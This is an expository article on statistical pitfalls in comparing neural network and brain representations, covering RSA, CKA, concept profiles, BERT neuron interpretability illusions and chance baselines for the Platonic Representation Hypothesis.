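Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, re-examined an earlier, surprising result by the same author. An untrained image network had resembled V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, more closely than a trained network did. If that were right, training would make a network less like V1.

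The comparison uses two tables, one for the network and one for the brain scans, which list how much the responses to each pair of images differ. The difference between two responses is one minus their correlation across the network's units or across the brain's voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables.

This correlation subtracts each image's average over the voxels but not each voxel's average over the images. Suppose three voxels respond to one image with 11, 20 and 29, and to another with 9, 20 and 31. The two responses have a correlation of 1, mostly because they share the voxels' averages of 10, 20 and 30. Subtracting those averages leaves 1, 0, −1 and −1, 0, 1, which have a correlation of −1.

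Leutenegger compared three ways of preparing the scans, in two public datasets. Positive numbers mean that the untrained network scored higher.

| Preparation of the scans | THINGS (3 people) | NSD (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Normalised over all of a person's trials | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Normalised within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The untrained network did better than the trained one when the shared profile stayed in the data. Normalising over all trials did not remove the profile from THINGS because the 720 images in the analysis came from a single session, which had its own average. With the profile present, the tables mostly reflected how strongly the brain or the network responded to each image, and this was truer of the untrained network's table than of the trained one's. Removing this response-strength component from both tables changed the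 difference in NSD from +0.116 to −0.009. Standardising the network's units also removed nearly all of the advantage.

The trained network scored higher in both datasets with a different method, which predicted each voxel's response from the network's activations. This method fits a constant for each voxel, so a shared profile can't affect it.

The study also shows that the baseline depends on the choice of untrained network. Leutenegger tested two untrained networks that differed only in the stored averages their normalisation layers used. In one person's data, the two networks' scores differed by 0.047, more than the 0.028 difference between the untrained and trained networks.

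The chance score is not always zero. When Leutenegger assigned the network's responses to the wrong images, the prediction method scored about −0.08 instead of the expected zero. The method pools predictions from several rounds of fitting, which produces a negative correlation when the predictor is useless, so a score of zero would have been above chance.

The number of independent training seeds limits how small the p-value can be in the main test on THINGS, which randomly flips the sign of each seed's result. Five seeds allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32 (0.031) for a one-sided test and 2/32 (0.0625) for a two-sided one, regardless of the number of images.

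Several results remain unexplained, and 24 of the study's 88 advance predictions failed. With Euclidean distance instead of correlation, the untrained network was still ahead by 0.023 in THINGS under all three preparations. Subtracting a shared profile doesn't change Euclidean distances, so the profile can't be the cause. This advantage did not appear in NSD.

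## How the choice of probe dataset changes which units match

Two units may match better than a chance baseline on one probe dataset but not on another. The same unit can appear to detect different features on different datasets, and an unlucky choice of dataset can make two systems look alike when they respond to different features.

### Ranking a unit against itself

Researchers can check whether a unit's behaviour carries over by measuring one network on two datasets and asking whether each unit still matches itself. The datasets have no inputs in common, so the researchers need a description of each unit that works on both. If annotators have labelled both datasets with the same list of concepts, the researchers can use a *concept profile*, which lists the unit's average response to each concept:

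$$p^{(d)}_{u,c}=\frac{1}{|I^{(d)}_c|}\sum_{x\in I^{(d)}_c} a_u(x)$$

Here *a_u*(*x*) is unit *u*'s response to input *x*, and *I* is the set of inputs in dataset *d* that have the label *c*. The researchers correlate a unit's concept profile on dataset 1 with every unit's concept profile on dataset 2, rank the units by correlation, and record the rank of the original unit.

In this invented example, the network has four units and the datasets share four concepts. Each cell gives the average response on dataset 1, then on dataset 2.

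| Unit | Dog | Car | Tree | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 10 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| B | 8 / 8 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| C | 9 / 9 | 5 / 7 | 6 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| D | 9 / 9 | 5 / 7 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| *Average* | *9 / 9* | *5 / 7* | *5 / 3* | *1 / 1* |

The correlations between the profiles are:

| Dataset 1 | A on dataset 2 | B | C | D | Unit's own rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 |
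| B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 3 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 3 |

All the scores are high, averaging 0.86, because all four units respond most to dogs and least to sky. In a real network, this could happen if the dog photographs had more contrast. But the units' own ranks average 2, which is little better than the 2.5 expected by chance. The shared pattern differs slightly between the datasets, since cars get stronger responses in dataset 2 and trees get weaker ones, and this is enough to make B and D match other units better than themselves.

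Subtracting the average row from every unit's profile, separately for each dataset, fixes this. Unit A then has +1 for dogs and −1 for cars on both datasets, and B has the reverse. C has +1 for trees and −1 for sky, and D has the reverse. Each unit now correlates with itself at 1, with its opposite at −1 and with the other two at 0, so every unit ranks first among its own matches.

The average of the 16 scores has fallen from 0.86 to 0. The average is always 0 after the subtraction if the adjusted profiles are equally strong, because deviations from an average add up to zero. A modest score of 0.3 that would have been worthless as evidence before the subtraction could therefore be good evidence now.

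Subtraction has drawbacks, though. An adjusted profile describes a unit relative to the rest of the pool, so adding or removing units changes every profile. If nearly all the units respond to dogs, a unit that does not respond to dogs will look as if dogs suppress it. A unit that follows the common pattern exactly has an adjusted profile of all zeros, so its correlations are undefined, like those of a silent unit. If the common pattern makes up most of the response, the remainder may be mostly noise.

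The number of concepts limits how many units the test can tell apart. With 50 concepts, the correlation between two unrelated profiles has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best of 1,000 unrelated candidates would reach about 0.45. Adding photographs makes each average more precise, but only a longer list of concepts lowers this figure.

A low rank also doesn't prove that a unit behaves differently on the two datasets. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, with a strength of 10, and grass appears in 80% of the dog photographs in dataset 1 but in 10% of those in dataset 2. The unit's average response to dog photographs falls from 8 to 1, although its response to grass is the same. Fitting all the labels together in a regression would separate the effect of dogs from that of grass, provided that each sometimes appears without the other.

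### Neuron 221

Many researchers interpret a unit by looking at the few inputs that activate it most and naming what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether such interpretations hold up on new text. They ran an unmodified copy of BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: one of Quora questions, two of different samples of Wikipedia, and one of sentences from novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer outputs at a marker that BERT uses to summarise the sentence.

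On the Quora dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, they were statements about past events that began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone using only one dataset would have found a clear interpretation of the neuron that the other datasets contradicted.

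To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted sum of neurons), or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen.

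| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences than in the top sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a more natural unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

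The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report what share of neurons changed meaning, and the average may be based on only a few neurons. The paper refers to 25 neurons, but its per-dataset totals also add up to 25, so each of the 25 seems to be one neuron annotated on one dataset. If every neuron appeared on all four datasets, there were only six or seven neurons.

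### Why the patterns change

One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that the datasets cover different parts of the language. A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's outputs which dataset most sentences came from. The sentences furthest in a given direction will therefore differ between datasets, just as the northernmost towns in France and Japan have little in common except being far north.

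That explains why the patterns differ. The researchers suggest that the patterns exist in the first place because of clustering. BERT gives similar outputs to similar sentences, so the top ten for any direction often come from the same cluster and share a subject, even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject. To test this, they compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close they were to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but such small overlaps make it hard to say that clustering is the main cause.

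Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. These hubs rank highly for many neurons, which makes unrelated neurons look as if they detect the same thing. They don't fully explain the illusion, because it remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of questions.

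The last explanation is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some patterns probably depended on the annotator.

BERT's neurons may still have some stable meaning. The researchers took 915 tokens that were common in all four datasets and sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation. They then checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. On a single dataset, chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. Between 23% and 30% of pairs had one on each dataset, and 1.9% had one on all four.

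In about 1.6% of pairs, the trend went in the same direction on all four datasets. Given the rate on each dataset, we would expect this in only about 0.06% of pairs if the datasets' trends were unrelated, so some neurons track something general. But only about one in 14 of the steady trends in the novels was also steady on the other three datasets. The tokens with the most widespread trends were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", so some of these neurons may track the type or length of a sentence rather than a concept.

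These trends are close to concept profiles. Each neuron has a list of 915 trends on each dataset, so researchers could take a neuron's list from one dataset, rank all 768 neurons by how similar their lists from another dataset are to it, and see where the same neuron ranks. This test would use every sentence, whereas the annotators saw only ten. A neuron could pass even if its top ten sentences changed completely.

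Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same illusion in images. Ramaswamy and colleagues' neuron 239, which detected pool tables in one collection of photographs and horses in another, looks like an example. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a related problem with simplified networks. The annotation figures come from the last layer of one 2018 model, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers from current language models.

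### Representational similarity analysis

The opposite error is false agreement, in which two systems respond to different features but get a high similarity score. Much of the evidence concerns *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a neuroscience method for comparing whole layers or brain regions, which Leutenegger used to compare image networks with the visual cortex. RSA builds a table for each system, called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, that lists how much the system's responses differ between each pair of inputs. It then correlates the two tables.

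RSA compares distances rather than units, so it can compare systems with different numbers of units, or even a computer program with a monkey's brain. But the distances don't show which features produced them. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that registers only shininess and another that registers only shape. The two would produce similar tables of distances for pictures of balloons, light bulbs and dogs, because balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and rounded, while dogs are neither.

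The first demonstration compared the same two systems on two datasets of points on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depended only on the distance between them, and in the other it depended only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. One dataset had clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart, so points in different clusters were dissimilar in both systems, and the systems' similarity tables correlated strongly. The other dataset had clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation was low.

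### A network that looked at one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then built the same effect into image networks.

1. They trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the distances between the classes in its last convolutional layer.
2. They searched for ten positions in the image whose distances from one another matched the distances between the classes, with a rank correlation above 0.9.
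3. They added a single pixel to every photograph, at the position assigned to its class.
4. They trained a second network on the altered photographs.

The second network learned to classify the photographs from the pixel alone. Its accuracy was perfect on the altered photographs and close to chance on the originals. On the altered photographs, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as that between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the researchers chose pixel positions whose distances from one another didn't match the distances between the classes. Without the pixels, it was low in every case.

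A repeat of the experiment used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, with small white patches instead of pixels. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the macaque data as well as a network trained on natural photographs.

In both experiments, the researchers had placed the pixels or patches to imitate the system they were comparing, an arrangement very unlikely to occur by chance in a real dataset. In their last experiment, they placed the pixels by hand without using the brain data. They used six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and natural objects, and followed the obvious hierarchy, putting pixels for living things near each other and, among those, pixels for faces near other faces. The resulting networks still matched human brain scans as well as an ordinary network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

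This makes false agreement more plausible in practice, because many features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, texture and colour, so a system that used any one of these could produce roughly the same table. The experiments still differed from ordinary practice. The macaques and people had seen the photographs without the patches or pixels added for the networks. For the CIFAR-10 scores, the researchers used only 50 photographs, chosen because they were typical of their class. This gives more weight to distances between classes, which the pixels imitated. Dujmović and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that such a coincidence explains any published result.

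Neither a shuffling test nor new photographs from the same source would reveal this error. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes methods that treat the inputs as a random sample, so that conclusions extend to the population they came from. These methods can't correct the error if shiny objects tend to be round throughout that population. Researchers have to test both systems on inputs that separate the two properties, such as matt balloons and shiny cubes. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such experiments and a wider variety of datasets.

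Subtracting the mean from activations isn't a safe general remedy. Dujmović and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can change which conditions look most alike, making clearly different tables highly correlated, or the reverse. It makes sense to report results both with and without the subtraction.

Some philosophers hold a view called holism, on which a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. Two systems with the same distances would then represent the world in the same way by definition, so agreement of this kind would not be false. Even then, the result would hold only for the inputs tested, because the distances change with the dataset. Holism also can't support a claim about shared features in the sense used here, because a feature is a property of the input.

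RSA can also miss differences in how a layer divides its work among units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 of them with an extra training goal that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds reached about 98.5% accuracy. The average RSA score was 0.961 between specialised and ordinary networks and 0.958 between different ordinary networks, and CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons.

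A measure that compares how the units' activation profiles are spread out fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks were also less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% versus 32%). RSA and CKA scores could therefore be high even when the networks had very different units and behaved somewhat differently.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Some false agreement between networks comes from the inputs. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will produce similar responses in the early layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared the first layers of two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. On 20 photographs, the CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10.

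Their correction resembles the subtraction of a common pattern from concept profiles, but it works on pairs of inputs. Let *K* be a network's table of similarities between inputs, and let *K*⁰ be the same kind of table calculated from the raw pixels. Cui and colleagues fit the multiple of *K*⁰ that best predicts *K* and keep what is left:

$$dK = K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

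Then they compare the two networks' remainders using CKA or RSA, and call the results dCKA and dRSA. (For dCKA, they also have to adjust the remainders slightly, because CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues.)

An invented example with three photographs, and so three pairs, shows how much this can change:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the pixels | 2 | 1 | 0 |
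| Network 1 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Network 1 after correction | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Network 2 after correction | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The two networks' similarities have a correlation of 0.96. The best multiple is 10 for both, and subtracting it leaves remainders with a correlation of −1, so everything the networks had in common came from the pixels. For the real first layers, the correction reduced the scrambled pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected.

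Cui and colleagues next tested whether the correction helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a network trained on ImageNet, since the early layers of such networks should have learned similar features. For the null distribution, they made 50 random networks from the ImageNet network and compared them with each other. They made the random networks in two ways, by adding large amounts of noise to the weights and by shuffling the weights within each layer. They counted a trained pair as identified if its similarity exceeded the upper end of the null distribution's 95% interval.

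The table gives the percentage of trained pairs identified, first against the noisy networks and then against the shuffled ones. A block is a group of two or three layers.

| Block | CKA | dCKA | RSA | dRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| 4 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
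| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 or less | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The correction made a large difference in the first half of the network and almost none in the second. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes, but they also note that the effect of the pixels on deep layers may be too complicated to remove by subtracting a multiple of one table. Subtracting the similarities of the previous layer instead helped in the deeper blocks, but it also discarded everything the earlier layers had learned. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because all 50 trained pairs include the same ImageNet network.

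The correction also made comparisons more consistent across datasets. Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a trained network and tested whether less noisy versions were reliably rated closer to the original on 19 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. CKA passed in 18% of cases and dCKA in 29%.

The correction removes only the agreement that pixel similarity accounts for. A fur detector and a dog detector can still agree afterwards, because pixel similarity captures neither fur nor dogs very well. The correction can also remove agreement that comes from a real shared feature. If two networks had both learned to measure brightness, much of their agreement would disappear with the pixel similarities.

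### Do models that agree on one dataset agree on another?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* covers a far wider range of inputs, from pets and flowers to satellite pictures and medical scans. The researchers measured the CKA between all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. They then correlated the 2,016 scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset. These correlations averaged 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores agreed much more closely for some pairs of datasets than for others.

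A correlation of 0.756 means that the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on another. Scores from one dataset can therefore show which pairs of models are generally alike, but they are not reliable for a particular pair. Scores changed little between datasets for pairs with very high or very low average similarity, and changed most for pairs in the middle. Photographs of aircraft and two collections of medical images gave results unlike those of almost any other dataset.

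Consistency depended mainly on how the models had been trained. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between models trained on labelled images and models trained on captioned ones. The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, so its representations carry over less well to datasets without those categories.

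There are other possible explanations. The models trained with captions were all fairly similar, while the self-supervised models had very different training tasks. Correlations tend to be higher when values are more spread out, so this variety alone could have raised the self-supervised models' consistency, as the researchers also mention. The effect of training method is also hard to separate from that of training data, because only models trained on captions had used the largest datasets.

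As a partial control, the researchers picked six models, one for each combination of two architectures and the three kinds of training, and compared each with the rest. Similarities to self-supervised models were still the most consistent. This rules out architecture as the explanation, but the variety of the self-supervised models remains a possible one, because the comparison groups were the same as before.

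A separate test used four architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on photographs of places. The models trained on places were more consistent across datasets, but four models make only six pairs, so each correlation was calculated from six points.

All these results are for whole layers. Two layers could have the same CKA on every dataset even if the best matches between their units changed from one dataset to another, so the consistency of single-unit matches has to be tested separately.

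The choice of dataset also affects whether accurate models look alike. On flowers and pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two highly accurate models were very different. On ImageNet, many pairs were highly accurate but had low similarity. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied pictures and backgrounds allow several successful strategies, while telling one flower from another allows fewer. Testing on only one of these datasets could therefore mislead someone about whether good models generally converge on the same representation.

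## Searching over layers and comparing neighbourhoods

The best-known claim that good models converge covers both images and text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

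Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They tested this by comparing whole layers. A model has dozens of layers, so a chance baseline has to account for the search among them as well as the similarity score.

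### Comparing neighbours

Huh and colleagues scored two layers by comparing which inputs lie closest together in each. For every input *i*, they listed the *k* inputs with the most similar responses in network 1, did the same in network 2, and counted the inputs on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_1(i)\cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

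Here *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the two lists and *n* is the number of inputs. This score is usually called mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, although an input can be on *i*'s list without *i* being on its list. The neighbours are inputs rather than units. When one model takes pictures and the other takes text, input *i* is a picture for the first and its caption for the second.

This invented example uses five photographs, and *k* is 2. Network 1 groups the photographs by the kind of object, and network 2 groups them mostly by whether the scene is indoors.

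| Photograph | Two nearest in network 1 | Two nearest in network 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | Dog on a sofa, cat | Car, bus | 0 |
| Dog on a sofa | Dog on a lawn, cat | Cat, dog on a lawn | 2 |
| Cat | Dog on a sofa, dog on a lawn | Dog on a sofa, dog on a lawn | 2 |
| Car | Bus, cat | Bus, dog on a lawn | 1 |
| Bus | Car, cat | Car, dog on a lawn | 1 |

The lists share six of ten places, so the overlap is 0.6. That sounds high, but chance alone gives 0.5. Each photograph has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, and network 2 puts *k* of them on its list. If the networks are unrelated, any one neighbour from network 1's list has probability *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being on network 2's list. There are *k* such neighbours, so the expected number in common is *k*²/(*n* − 1), and dividing by *k* gives

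$$E[\text{overlap}]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance value is 10/1,023, or 0.0098. At that level, the two networks share an average of about one neighbour for every ten inputs.

The formula doesn't contain the number of neurons, so a wide layer has no advantage over a narrow one. Hubs don't change the average either, because shuffling the inputs makes every pair equally likely to be neighbours, but they can change the spread. If the inputs were independent, the chance overlap would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, but researchers have to run the shuffles to find the spread for real layers.

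Overlap scores from collections of different sizes are not comparable. With a million inputs, the chance value falls to 0.00001, but the test also becomes harder. The ten nearest pictures among a million are probably much more alike than the ten nearest among a thousand, so two models have to agree on finer distinctions to get the same score.

### What an overlap of 0.16 could mean

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide set of visual tasks had similar neighbourhoods, while weaker models varied more. The researchers then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted web text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of vision models. Overlap was highest for CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures with captions, and fell after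 further training on image classification.

The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

An overlap of 0.16 is far above the chance value of 0.0098, but two models could reach it by agreeing only on broad topics. Suppose the 1,024 pairs covered 16 topics, such as buildings and animals, with 64 pairs in each. If both models picked their 10 neighbours at random from the right topic, the expected overlap would be 10/63, or about 0.16. Shuffling within topics would show whether the models agree on anything finer.

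Some of the gap below 1 may arise because captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues found that overlap rose with longer, more detailed captions. They acknowledge that their argument applies strictly only when picture and text carry the same information, and that some ideas, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", are hard to show in a picture. They also say that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge.

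### Why wide layers look alike

Unlike overlap, CKA has a chance value that depends on the networks. Its linear version adds up the squared covariances between the two layers' neurons. When measured on *n* inputs, the correlation between two unrelated neurons averages zero, but its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). Squares are never negative, so they can't cancel out in the sum. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two unrelated layers have *d*₁ and *d*₂ neurons, all uncorrelated and with a variance of 1, the sum averages *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1).

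CKA divides this sum by a measure of each layer's similarity to itself, which also grows with width. For two layers of the same width *d*, the divisor is about *d* + *d*²/(*n* − 1). The *d* comes from pairing each neuron with itself, and the rest comes from chance correlations within the layer. This gives a chance value of roughly

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d+d^2/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n-1+d}$$

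For 1,024 inputs, the two measures compare as follows.

| Neurons per layer | Chance value of linear CKA | Chance value of overlap (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

Real layers have lower chance values of CKA than these because their neurons are correlated and so vary in fewer independent directions. But the effect also appears in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths from the same family, using the same 1,024 pictures each time. The CKA score needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

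Width also exaggerates real similarity. Suppose two layers would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. If the layers are as wide as the number of inputs, the measured score would be about 0.63 under the same assumptions. As the width increases further, the score approaches 1, regardless of how much the layers share. Bigger models usually have wider layers, so raw CKA can rise with model size even if bigger models are no more alike than smaller ones.

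Other measures behaved differently in Gröger and colleagues' simulations with random data. RSA stayed near zero at every width. The mean CCA correlation peaked when the width was close to the number of inputs and then declined. An unbiased version of CKA removes most of the inflation by leaving out each input's similarity to itself.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model. Researchers therefore often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,280 for a 32-layer model and a 40-layer model.

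If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,280 would average 3.3. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper models still reach higher maximum scores by chance. They also tend to be wider, which raises the chance score of each pair.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole search on shuffled data.

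1. Score every pair of layers and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order for all its layers.
3. Score every pair again and record the highest score, whichever pair it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. Sort the real result together with the shuffled ones, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
6. Set any score at or below the threshold to zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect score is still 1:

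$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

An overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.012 becomes 0.15, while a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 becomes 0.11. The same shuffles also give a permutation p-value for the highest score, which is valid if the inputs are exchangeable.

Using the same shuffled order for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers. If each layer were shuffled separately, the layer pairs would behave more like independent attempts, so the highest chance score would be too high and the test could miss real similarity.

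Correcting each pair of layers separately is not enough if only the best corrected score is reported. If every pair has a 5% chance of passing when nothing is shared, about 7 of 144 pairs will pass, or 64 of 1,280, so the best corrected score will almost certainly be above zero. The invented example below has two layers per model and four shuffles.

| | A1 with B1 | A1 with B2 | A2 with B1 | A2 with B2 | Highest |
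|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The best real pair, A2 with B1, scores higher than it does in any of the four shuffles, so its p-value is 1/5, the lowest possible with four shuffles. But the researcher chose that pair for its high score. Three of the four shuffles produced a higher score somewhere in the table, so the p-value for the search is 4/5.

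Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with random data for models of 2 to 128 layers. The highest CKA score rose with the number of layers, both raw and after correcting each pair of layers separately. Only repeating the search for each shuffle removed the trend. This adds little computation for CKA and overlap, because the similarities within each model are calculated once and each shuffle only relabels them. On one older graphics card, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for overlap.

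### Convergence after the correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison between vision and language models. They used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, 12 language models and 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs. For each measure, they correlated a language model's capability, taken from Huh and colleagues' ranking, with its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
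|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After the correction, the trend in CKA mostly disappeared, the trend in unbiased CKA disappeared completely, and the trend in overlap hardly changed. The formula for unbiased CKA already removes most of the width effect, so the search over layers probably explains much of the trend it had before the correction.

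These correlations measure how steadily similarity rises with capability, not how much similarity there is. All 204 pairs were significantly above chance on both CKA and overlap, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles can give. So vision and language models have some similarity in their overall geometry, but there is little evidence that it grows as language models improve.

The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is too weak to establish a trend but not low enough to rule one out. The 204 pairs include only 12 language models, and 12 independent models would produce a correlation that large by chance about one time in seven. The choice of vision models also matters. On a subset with only four of them, a measure mathematically identical to linear CKA here fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

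Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe this as a refinement, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. Huh and colleagues' main results stand because they used overlap, the measure whose trend survived. Their theory is less well supported because it makes a prediction about the whole geometry. They showed that in an idealised world where every observation corresponds to exactly one event, certain learning methods would give pictures and text the same table of similarities, apart from a constant.

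According to Gröger and colleagues, even the local agreement covers only which inputs are neighbours, not how far apart they are. Part of their evidence comes from CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which counts only extremely close inputs as similar. Its raw scores were near 1, but after correction they fell to about zero, and most were not significant. This may be weak evidence, because if the kernel is so narrow that almost every input is similar only to itself, the two models' similarity tables will match regardless of what the models have learned and will contain little information about distances.

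Gröger and colleagues mention two limits. Representational similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report whether there is evidence of convergence but can't prove convergence. Their guarantees also assume exchangeable inputs, so groups of related pictures would require a restricted shuffle. They found the same contrast between CKA and overlap when comparing language models with video models, although small video models showed little alignment with any language model.

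### Is the agreement really local?

Overlap compares only the identities of nearby inputs, while CKA compares numerical similarities among all inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances.

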